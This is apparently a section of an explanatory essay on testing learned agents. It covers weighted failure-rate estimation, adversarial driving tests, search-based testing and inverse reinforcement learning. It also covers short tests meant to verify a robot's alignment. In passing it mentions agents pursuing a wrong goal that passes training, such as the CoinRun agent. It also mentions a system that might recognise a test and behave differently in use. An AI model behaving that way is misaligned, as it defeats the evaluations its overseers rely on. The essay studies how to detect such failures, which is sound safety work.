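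Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the second network underestimates the risk in some situations, a test of limited length will often underestimate the failure rate. They suggest also running an ordinary random test alongside the weighted one, and using the random test's result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the work.

They also worked out which test distribution gives the most precise estimate. Each situation should appear in proportion to

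$$D(s)\sqrt{f(s)}$$

For the robot that drops both kinds of cup, this means wetting about one in eight test cups rather than one in two. Real testers don't know $f(s)$, so Uesato and colleagues used their second network's predictions instead.

For driving, the researchers needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 random episodes. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These savings, about 15-fold and 34-fold, are large but far smaller than the savings in finding a single failure, because an estimate of the failure rate has to account for every kind of failure. To know the true rates for this comparison, they first had to run 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes.

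Weighting also changes what engineers can conclude from a clean run. After 1,000 clean random episodes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the engineers wet half the cups and none is dropped, the overall limit rises to about 0.6%, because a failure with a dry cup would have a weight of 1.98. But the limit on wet-cup failures, as a share of all real use, falls from 0.3% to 0.006%. The weighted test therefore gives much better evidence about wet cups, the danger the engineers had in mind, but weaker evidence about everything else.

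### Testing cars in hostile traffic

Driverless cars are an obvious use for this method because random testing would take hundreds of millions of miles. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which the surrounding cars are simulated and usually behave like human drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them perform a risky manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

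The program knows how likely each manoeuvre is in ordinary traffic and how likely it is in the test. If $u_k$ is what the other cars do at step $k$ in situation $s_k$, the weight of a whole episode is

$$W = \prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

where $P$ is the probability in ordinary traffic and $q$ the probability in the test. If human drivers would cut in once in 10,000 such moments and the test makes it happen half the time, that step contributes a factor of 0.0002. Multiplying hundreds of such factors would make the weights vary wildly and ruin the estimate. The other cars therefore drive normally at almost every step, and those steps contribute a factor of 1.

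Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train a network to cause crashes, because nearly all the training data came from uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments, over 99% of the total, and trained only on the rest.

The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane highway. The car crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million drives in ordinary traffic, and about 3.2 times in 1,000 in hostile traffic. The raw crash rate in hostile traffic was therefore about 20,000 times too high, but after weighting it agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 hostile drives, compared with 190 million ordinary ones. For 25-kilometre trips, the averages were 1,800 hostile drives and 1.7 million ordinary ones.

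Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln with open-source driving software, on two empty test tracks. The software received simulated traffic as if it were real. The crash estimates needed 156 drives on the highway track and 117 on the urban one to reach the precision that would take more than 20 million drives on each in ordinary traffic.

A test that causes more crashes is not always better. In one variant, the network trained on the traffic it was controlling. It caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate. A tester who chose between the two versions by number of crashes might well have picked the wrong one.

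The results also depend on the traffic model. Feng and colleagues show that 91,000 hostile drives can replace 190 million drives in their simulated traffic, which varies the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles but not other conditions, such as the weather. They say that these could be added with enough data. Until then, the test could miss that a car brakes too late on ice.

### When random testing keeps up

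Many researchers have developed search methods since 2018, and they usually report that their own method beats random testing. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) describes STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to repeatedly change and recombine the most promising candidates. A model steers the search towards episodes it predicts are likely to contain a fault. STARLA found significantly more faults than the same number of random episodes on two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley.

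Independent comparisons from 2026 are less favourable to search methods. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) reports how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 runs. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz are *fuzzers*, which make many small changes to earlier test cases and keep the promising ones. Quality diversity searches for failures that differ from each other, and G-Model uses a generative neural network to produce unusual situations. Prior Random Testing is Lin and colleagues' own method.

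| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, all four existing search methods needed more tests than random testing. Most of the differences on Lunar Lander could be due to chance, since the average for random testing has a standard error of about 120 tests. The differences on Cart Pole are larger and harder to explain by chance. Several of the methods search for low rewards, but every successful Cart Pole episode earns exactly 500 points, even if the pole nearly fell, so the rewards can't guide these methods towards failures.

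Prior Random Testing uses human knowledge instead of rewards. The tester states which starting conditions make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed. The method tries those first and keeps each new test far from earlier ones, in case the agent also fails on easier tasks. It beat random testing on all four tasks, although MDPFuzz needed far fewer tests on Mountain Car. But the tester has to know what makes a task hard for this agent. An engineer testing the window robot would probably think of heavy cups and cluttered floors before a sink on an inside wall.

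*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) gave random testing and five search methods 12 hours each on three tasks. On a two-legged walking robot, random testing found 8,026 crashes, second to an updated version of MDPFuzz with 11,945. It also came second on Mountain Car. On CARLA, a city driving simulator, it came fourth with 157 crashes. MDPFuzz again found the most, averaging 291, though its results varied a lot between runs.

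Random testing did well partly because it was fast. On the walking robot it completed about 445,000 episodes, while SeqDivFuzz, which checks during each episode whether the behaviour is new, completed only 7,400. The ranking could change if each episode needed a real robot and a person to reset it. The quality-diversity method came third, but it looks much better if only a few episodes can be run, because 5.6% of its episodes with the walking robot ended in a crash, compared with 1.8% of random ones.

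The crash count also doesn't show how many different problems a method has found. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if either the starting situation or the robot's path differed, so one fault could produce thousands of counted crashes. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by behaviour, random testing had found about six groups on average, MDPFuzz only two and G-Model about ten. The methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting situations, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

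*DreamTest* (October 2026) found a much bigger advantage for search when it counted only novel failures. Random testing and MDPFuzz each found fewer than one on average in a parking task and a model-car task, and at most four with a humanoid. DreamTest runs its search in a learned model of the environment and then tests the agent. It found 22% to 79% more novel failures than the best competing combinations of a learned model and a search algorithm, which averaged between 6.8 and 17.6. No single search algorithm was best on every task.

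Differences in how often the agents failed probably explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Kang and colleagues tested agents that failed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random episodes, so random testing quickly found many crashes. Lin and colleagues' agents failed in about 0.06% to 0.23% of episodes, and Uesato and colleagues' humanoid failed in about 0.001%. A search can save far more work when failures are that rare, but it also needs better information about where to look. Uesato and colleagues got this information from weaker agents, and Lin and colleagues got it from people who understood the task.

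### The older dispute in software testing

Software engineers argued about directed and random testing long before anyone tested learned agents this way. Simulations by Duran and Ntafos in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984) suggested that random testing, which many engineers had assumed was the worst method available, could often be more cost-effective than *partition testing*, the usual alternative. In partition testing, a tester divides the possible inputs into groups and tries some from every group.

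The window robot shows how this can happen. If $n_g$ tests come from group $g$ and the robot fails in a share $f_g$ of that group, the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_g (1-f_g)^{n_g}$$

Suppose the engineers sort the 1,000 kitchens by tile colour into ten groups of 100 and run five random episodes in each. If both odd kitchens have blue tiles, the chance of finding the fault is $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%. With fifty episodes drawn at random from all the kitchens, the chance is 9.5%, so sorting by tile colour barely raises it.

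Running the same number of episodes for each tile colour can also make the test worse. If 900 kitchens have white tiles, including both odd ones, and the other nine colours share the remaining 100, then five episodes per colour have only a 1.1% chance of finding the fault. But if the engineers group the kitchens by whether the sink is under the window, one episode in the smaller group is enough to find it.

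In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), Hamlet and Taylor similarly found that partition testing was more valuable than random testing only when testers based partitions narrowly on expected faults and the inputs in those partitions were likely to cause failures. They also argued that successful partition tests, as usually practised, did little to justify confidence in a program. The 2026 results fit these findings well, since Prior Random Testing did best where its users had correctly guessed what would make the agent fail.

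In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini compared *debug testing*, which looks for faults so that engineers can fix them, with *operational testing*, which draws cases as they occur in real use to assess reliability. They judged each method by how reliable a program would be after engineers had fixed every failure the tests found. Each method produced the more reliable program in some situations.

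Suppose a program has one fault that affects 1% of uses and 100 faults that each affect one use in a million. If a directed search finds 50 of the rare faults, fixing them lowers the failure rate only from 1.01% to 1.005%. A random test of 300 cases has a 95% chance of finding the common fault, and fixing it lowers the rate to 0.01%. Once that fault is gone, random testing finds the others very slowly, and a directed search is more useful. A directed search may also be the better choice from the start if one of the rare faults could kill somebody.

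Whichever method finds the faults, a rate claim about the repaired program needs new random or properly weighted tests.

### Impossible situations and missed failures

A search that only tries to make a system fail may produce situations that could never occur. Zolfagharian and colleagues make this criticism of attacks that alter the state of an agent's environment. Uesato and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing every candidate from the ordinary distribution. Importance sampling also helps by giving failures in impossible situations a weight of zero, but the tester still wastes an episode on each one.

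A situation may also be possible but hopeless. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to avoid such situations when testing agents in the video game Super Mario Bros. A search program plays until the character dies, then steps back and tries another move, repeating this until it finds a way through the level. The search also finds *boundary states*, where the character can still escape but a wrong move makes death certain. The testers then start the agent in or near these states. A failure from any later point would reveal nothing about the agent, since no policy could survive.

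Other testers run additional policies to check that a situation can be solved. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if an independently trained policy completed the same task. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) run several policies in each situation and define its difficulty as the share that fail. They set the difficulty to zero and leave the situation out if every policy fails. The remaining tests can be reused on new policies without repeating the search.

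This check can discard the most important cases. Suppose the engineers train five cup robots on the same kitchens, and all five learn to go to the window. They all fail in the two odd kitchens, so the method treats those kitchens as unsolvable and removes them, though a person would see that the robot could have walked to the sink. As when comparing two policies, at least one robot should be trained on different data.

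A search also depends on the rule that defines a failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car that ignores stop signs. It arrives sooner, so it may earn a higher reward than a careful car, and a search for low rewards would move away from the episodes where it ignores the signs. STARLA therefore searches for violations of stated requirements instead. But someone has to state those requirements, and the cup robot's engineers never wrote down that it should avoid the cat.

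Errors by the judge can do more damage in a search than in a random test. If the judge overlooks hairline cracks, the training records will list cracked cups as successes, and a network trained on those records will rate similar situations as safe. In a random test, cracked cups appear as often as they do in real use, and a person might notice one. If the judge wrongly rejects episodes with shiny cups, the search may return little except shiny cups. Automated audits of language models have the same weakness when another model judges the answers.

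A search can only find failures in the situations it can include. Even a perfect search of the ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end, would not reveal the agent's wrong goal.

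## How far can observed behaviour show what a system is aiming at?

Even if engineers knew exactly what a system does in every situation that can arise in one environment, they might still not know its goal, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour there. The difference could show up later, when the environment changes or the system becomes more capable.

### The rewards that fit a policy

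*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with an observed policy and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. This set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is equally good when nothing earns any reward.

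Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with the whole set of rewards that fit. In terms of action values, the *consistent reward set* for a policy $\pi$ in an environment $E$ is

$$K(E,\pi) = \left\{ R \;:\; Q_R^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_R^{\pi}(s,a) \ \text{for every } s \text{ and } a \right\}$$

A reward function is consistent with a policy if, in every situation, the policy's action is worth at least as much as any other. Amin and Singh also fix a lowest and a highest possible reward. Many researchers now try to learn the entire set of consistent reward functions instead of picking one, according to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

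A small example shows how different the members of the set can look. The cup robot stands at the kitchen door and can take the cup straight to the sink or stop at the table first. The episode ends when the cup is in the sink. The discount factor is 0.9, so each move of delay makes a reward count for 10% less.

| Reward function | Door to sink | Door to table | Table to sink | Total, straight | Total, via table |
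|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Original times 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Original plus a potential-based term | 1 | 1.8 | −1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original plus 1 for every move | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |

Going straight to the sink is optimal under the first four reward functions, although under the fourth it only ties with the detour. The third seems to favour the table and discourage going to the sink. It comes from giving each place $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here the table has a potential of 2 and the other places have 0. Walking to the table adds $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ to the reward and leaving it subtracts 2, but after discounting the two cancel.

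They cancel on every route. Over an episode of $T$ moves, the added terms sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of a final situation is zero by definition, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends only on where the robot started, so it doesn't change the ranking of the routes.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based term or multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Without more knowledge of the environment, no other change is guaranteed to leave the best policy the same. In the last row of the table, for example, a bonus for every move makes the detour worthwhile. Amin and Singh count adding a constant as harmless, but episodes never end in their setting, so the agent collects the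 constant whatever it does.

### When the ambiguity starts to matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether such ambiguity is a problem. Let $f(R)$ be the data that an agent with reward $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ whatever somebody wants to work out from the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all pairs of rewards,

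$$f(R_1)=f(R_2) \implies g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

If engineers know the whole optimal policy in one kitchen and want the best behaviour for that same kitchen, they can use any reward consistent with that policy, except degenerate ones, such as zero everywhere, that also make other policies optimal.

Engineers who only watch episodes know less, because an optimal policy may never visit some places. Skalse and colleagues show that observed behaviour leaves the reward in those places almost unconstrained. If the cup robot never enters the pantry, engineers can infer that the pantry isn't worth the trip, but not what the robot would do if somebody put it there.

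Even a potential-based term can become harmful when actions lead to different results. If the robot gets the extra 1.8 for *setting off* towards the table, whether or not it arrives, the best behaviour in the original kitchen stays the same, because there it always arrives. In a new kitchen, a child gate blocks the way and the robot stays at the door. It can set off again and again, which is worth $1.8/(1-0.9) = 18$ in total, while taking the cup to the sink is worth 1. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in one fixed environment identifies such rewards only up to potential-based terms and changes to events that never happen there. The terms are calculated from that environment's dynamics (the probabilities of what each action leads to), so they need not cancel elsewhere.

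If the reward depends on the result of an action, the ambiguity is larger still. Suppose a cup ends up upright in the sink half the time and on its side the other half. A reward of 1 for both results averages 1, and so does a reward of 11 for an upright cup and −9 for a fallen one. No behaviour in this kitchen could distinguish the two rewards. In a kitchen where nine cups in ten fall over, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages −7, and a robot with the second reward would keep cups away from the sink.

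Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the dynamics of two environments differ, a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly in the first environment can have any average value in the second. One example they give is the move from a simulator to the real world, since a simulator's dynamics are always slightly wrong. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't hold for rewards that depend only on the situation and the action.

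### Goals and mistakes

So far the robot has always chosen the best action for its goal, but real systems make mistakes. A common way to allow for this is to assume the agent picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's value and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With the original reward and a $\beta$ of 10, the robot at the door goes straight to the sink 73% of the time. Multiplying the reward by ten raises this to 99.995%.

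The frequency of these detours indicates how much reward the robot loses by taking them, but only if the observer knows $\beta$. A robot with the original reward and a $\beta$ of 10 behaves exactly like one with ten times the reward and a $\beta$ of 1, so behaviour doesn't show whether the rewards are larger or the robot is more sensitive to them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be learned if the observer assumes nothing about how rational the agent is. They were interested in machines that infer human preferences, but their argument covers any agent. They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly knows only that

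$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because we can choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The table gives four explanations for why a robot takes cups to the sink.

| Reward function | Planner | What the robot is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Cup in the sink | Chooses the best action | Aiming for the sink, competently |
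| Cup *not* in the sink | Chooses the worst action | Trying to keep cups out of the sink and always getting it wrong |
| Zero everywhere | Ignores the reward | Making these movements with no aim at all |
| 1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Aiming to make exactly these movements |

All four predict the same movements in every kitchen, so testing the robot in more kitchens can't separate them.

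The obvious response is that the last three explanations are absurd and that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work. They measure the complexity $K$ of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits can be used to compute the policy, by running the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. And anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into the third or fourth explanation with a few more lines of code. If $p_\pi$ is the planner that ignores its reward, then for every explanation $(p,R)$ that fits,

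$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. The explanation with the reversed goal is about as simple as the correct one, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner.

The size of $c$ depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. The simplicity rule still fails if it counts computing time as well as length.

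They also conjecture that the true explanation is usually *more* complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is about people. For instance, an irrelevant number can influence how much someone will pay for a product, and a full account of human planning would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is less convincing for a machine that combines a short reward function with a standard search algorithm, because the true explanation could then be about as short as any other. Even in that case, simplicity would not identify the true goal, because the explanation with the reversed goal would be about as short.

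If someone already knows what a system does in every situation, none of this affects their predictions. It matters when people use the inferred goal to predict something the policy doesn't already determine. One of the cup robots in the first section always heads for the sink but drops one cup in twenty. If the drops are mistakes, a better gripper and more practice should make them rarer. If the robot were aiming to drop the occasional cup, the same improvements would help it do so. A machine that tries to serve human preferences has an even harder task, because it has to do better than the behaviour it observes. If it can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is some possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could.

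### Goodman and Kripke

Nelson Goodman described a more general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support contradictory predictions about emeralds first examined after that time. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because they have used it successfully in past predictions. The window robot's behaviour also fits two rules. "Go to the sink" sounds more natural to a person than "go to the window", but a bright rectangle may well be the easier target for a neural network that receives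 camera images.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 and who now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All of the person's past answers fit both rules. Kripke argues that even if the person was always disposed to answer 125, dispositions can't define the rule they are following, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and one must already know the rule to say which answers are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann face the same difficulty in inferring planners and rewards from behaviour.

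### Is a unique goal necessary?

One reply is that people don't need to know a system's goal as long as it behaves acceptably in the situations that will arise. If a manufacturer sells the window robot only for kitchens with the sink under the window, no one will lose a cup because of its wrong goal. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that identifying a reward uniquely is often unnecessary, because all the plausible candidates lead to the same result. Even a tester who wants more than this needs to know only that the system's reward is one for which the intended behaviour is best.

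This reply is a good defence of the rate claim. It depends on the tester knowing the operating distribution, on that distribution staying the same, and on the system acting in use as it did in the test. A system that can recognise a test might act differently in use. The reply implies that many users can do without the goal claim, but it doesn't support that claim.

### Varying the environment

Another reply is to test the system in different environments, since a reward has to fit the behaviour in all of them. For environments $E^1,\dots,E^n$ with observed policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n$, the rewards that remain are those in

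$$K(E^1,\pi^1)\cap K(E^2,\pi^2)\cap\dots\cap K(E^n,\pi^n)$$

Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a small grid that always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a second square, *y*, but less. An experimenter can move the walls and discover that the agent heads for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most four.

If the experimenter can freely choose where each action leads, Amin and Singh need few environments. To find the situation with the highest reward, they pair up the candidates in each environment and let the agent stay or move to the partner, which eliminates half of the candidates. They find the lowest reward in the same way. Each further environment then lets the agent choose, in every other situation, between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Each choice halves the range in which that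 situation's reward can lie. The number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of situations and $\epsilon$ the permitted error. For 1,000 situations and an error of 1%, about 27 environments are enough: ten for the best situation, ten for the worst and seven for the gambles.

They also simulated a more realistic experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of 100 random mazes left the estimated value of at least one square off by more than 5.

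*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the approach to rewards that must carry over to new tasks. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes more recent work showing that two environments can be enough to identify the reward if their dynamics differ sufficiently, because potential-based terms that cancel in one need not cancel in the other. It also cites experiments in which purpose-designed environments gave more transferable rewards than randomly chosen ones. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid layouts with the same kinds of squares. A reward learned in one layout works in both, but a reward learned only in the other can fail when the layout changes.

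These results depend on strong assumptions. Amin and Singh assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment and acts optimally in each, and that the experimenter sees its complete policy. Robots with learned behaviour often become clumsy in unfamiliar scenes. If a robot can't reach a cup because it is in an unusual place, the calculation will treat the failure as a choice and assign the cup a low reward. Even with a perfect agent, no number of environments can exclude the zero reward, and Amin and Singh leave it out of their definition of success.

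### Using what engineers know about training

Besides observing a learned system's behaviour, engineers usually know which reward function they used, what the training situations looked like and how training changed the network. This makes some explanations of the behaviour much more plausible than others. For example, if training made high-reward actions more likely, it is hard to see how it could have produced a robot that aims to avoid sinks but always chooses the worst action for that aim.

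Armstrong and Mindermann accept that extra assumptions can solve their problem. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a likely goal or as approximately rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot establish. People routinely judge each other's aims and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few would be enough to infer the rest from data.

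Knowledge of training mainly affects the odds that engineers assign to each hypothesis before testing. Suppose they start with odds of 10 to 1 that their robot goes to the sink and not to the window. A clean episode in a kitchen with the sink under the window is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds are still 10 to 1 after 50 or 50,000 such episodes. If the engineers draw kitchens at random from all 1,000 layouts, each clean episode multiplies the odds of the window hypothesis by 0.998. The odds in favour of the sink rise to about 11 to 1 after 50 clean episodes and about 4,000 to 1 after 3,000. Random testing can confirm the goal here only because two of the layouts distinguish the hypotheses and the engineers considered just those two hypotheses.

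Training records are good evidence against goals that would have earned a low reward in training, but they are no evidence against a wrong goal that earned as much as the right one, such as running to the end of the level in CoinRun. To use this evidence, engineers also have to know which situations the training covered, and they may know this only roughly for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

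Armstrong and Mindermann end with an example in which a *black-box check*, which uses only inputs and outputs, cannot identify the goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Both goals lead her to call, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone could tell which goal she had by reading her code, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. The reader would still have to be sure that a variable called "Bob's behaviour" represents Bob's behaviour. In a neural network the variables have no names, so researchers would first have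 to work out what each part of the network represents.

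## Can a short, well-chosen test verify alignment?

A tester only needs to establish that the intended behaviour is best under a system's reward function, not identify that function exactly. Brown and colleagues built *Value Alignment Verification* on this idea, seeking a kind of driver's test that a person could give to any system with as few questions as possible. To pass, a system must come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable total, measured by the human's reward, from every situation. Exact alignment requires $\epsilon = 0$.

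### How each question narrows the possibilities

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a situation, such as whether the cup is in the sink. If $\phi(s)$ lists the features of situation $s$ and $w$ lists their weights, then

$$R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$$

The total reward of a path is also a weighted sum. Let $\Phi(A)$ be the discounted total of each feature along path $A$. A system that prefers path $A$ to path $B$ must have weights that satisfy

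$$w\cdot\left[\Phi(A)-\Phi(B)\right] > 0$$

With three features, each set of weights is a point in space, and the points that meet this condition lie on one side of a plane through the origin. One answer therefore rules out half of the space. A second question that gives a different plane can rule out part of the remaining half.

To build the test, the tester starts from the human's weights and works out the best action in every situation. Each comparison between a good action $a$ and a worse action $b$ gives one condition:

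$$w\cdot\left[\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\right] > 0$$

$\Phi(s,a)$ is the expected total of each feature if the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows the human's best policy. The weights that satisfy all the conditions form the acceptable region.

Suppose that every situation has a single best action. For any weights in the region, departing from the human's best policy once never increases the total reward. By the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, departing from it several times doesn't either. A robot that acts optimally for *any* weights in the region will therefore do what the human wants throughout that environment. The tester only has to check that the robot's weights lie in the region, and doesn't need to know their values.

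Most of the conditions are usually redundant because others imply them. A tester can find and drop the redundant ones using linear programming, a standard method for problems with many such inequalities. This may reduce hundreds of comparisons to two or three questions.

### The island example

Brown and colleagues illustrate the method with an island drawn as a grid. The human's weights are 50 for the goal, −1 for each land square and −50 for each water square. Two questions are enough: whether the robot would rather go to the goal than visit more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water.

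The table shows the calculation for each of the two questions, using a simple pair of paths and a discount factor of 0.9. The robot's weights are 10 for the goal, −1 for land and +5 for water.

| Better path | Worse path | Human's totals | Robot's totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight into the goal | Two land squares, then the goal | 50 and 38.6 | 10 and 6.2 |
| One land square, then the goal | One water square, then the goal | 44 and −5 | 8 and 14 |

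The robot agrees with the human on the first question and disagrees on the second, so it fails. A tester who stopped after the first question would have approved a robot that might never reach the goal. Staying in the water forever is worth $5/(1-0.9) = 50$ to the robot, five times as much as the goal.

If $g$, $l$ and $u$ are the weights for goal, land and water, the two questions test whether

$$l < 0.1\,g \quad\text{and}\quad u < l$$

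Suppose that from every square, at least one of the shortest routes to the goal stays on land. The first condition makes the goal worth more than staying on land for ever, so arriving sooner is always better. The second makes land better than water at every step. Any robot that meets both conditions and acts optimally will therefore take a shortest route over land, as the human would. A robot with weights of 5, −2 and −3 passes, and should, although its weights are very different from the human's. A robot whose weights were set by picking a random direction in space would pass only about one time in eight.

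The test questions have to be chosen for each map. If the island had a bay with a short cut across one water square, the robot with weights of 5, −2 and −3 would probably swim, while the human would walk a long way round to avoid the −50 for water. The second question would then have to compare these two routes, because a tester who reused the old questions would approve a misaligned robot.

Two questions are also enough for the cup robot. Suppose the features are "cup at the sink" and "cup at the window", with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the human's weights are 1 and 0. In the 998 ordinary kitchens the two features always occur together, so those kitchens test only whether $w_1+w_2>0$. The two odd kitchens test whether $w_1>w_2$. The window robot, with weights of 0 and 1, passes the first test and fails the second. With random episodes, the engineers needed 1,497 runs for a 95% chance of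 seeing the same fault.

### When a robot can only show its actions

These questions require a robot that can compare two whole paths, including paths it would never take. Many robots can't do this, so a tester can only put them in a situation and see what they do.

Brown and colleagues tried three tests of this kind. In each, the robot passes if, in every chosen situation, it picks an action that is best for the human. The first test uses critical states, where the human's action values differ by more than a threshold. The second, which comes from research on teaching by demonstration, uses a few paths that would teach a learner the human's reward and checks the robot's action at each step. The third removes the redundant conditions and checks the robot's action in the situations that produced the remaining ones.

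On the island, the critical-state test includes redundant squares, because many squares beside the water are critical for the same reason. The demonstration test also includes some redundant squares, because it covers whole paths. In further experiments on random grids, the critical-state test was less accurate than the other two, and its results depended on a careful choice of threshold.

None of these tests can verify alignment exactly, partly because a single action does not reveal ties. A robot whose reward is zero everywhere rates all actions equally, so it might happen to choose the right action in every test and do something else later. An action also depends on what the robot plans to do next. On an inland square, a robot heading for the water may take the same first step as one heading for the goal, so the right action doesn't establish the condition that a preference between two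 paths would.

Asking for an action in *every* situation would show exactly how a robot with a fixed policy behaves in that environment. But the test would no longer be short, and it still wouldn't show what the robot would do on a different map. Action tests are better at proving misalignment than alignment. If the robot acts optimally for its own reward, one clearly bad action is enough to fail it.

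### Drivers who can't write down their values

People can often say which of two drives they prefer without being able to put a number on comfort or safety. Brown and colleagues also studied this case in a simulated driving task, checking robots' answers against a person's preferences between pairs of drives. One test classified all the robots correctly with six questions. In a pilot study with real people, accuracy was 72%.

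A test of six questions with two possible answers each is reasonably good at ruling out luck, since a robot that guesses has only a 1 in 64 chance of passing, but it works poorly when the answer key contains mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each question, all six answers will be right only 53% of the time. A tester who requires full agreement would then fail almost half of the perfectly aligned robots. Allowing one disagreement would let 89% of them pass, but it would also raise a guessing robot's chance of passing from 1.6% to 11%.

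The 72% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the robots were aligned. If 72% of them were misaligned, a tester could match that accuracy by failing every robot.

### Two environments for an infinite family

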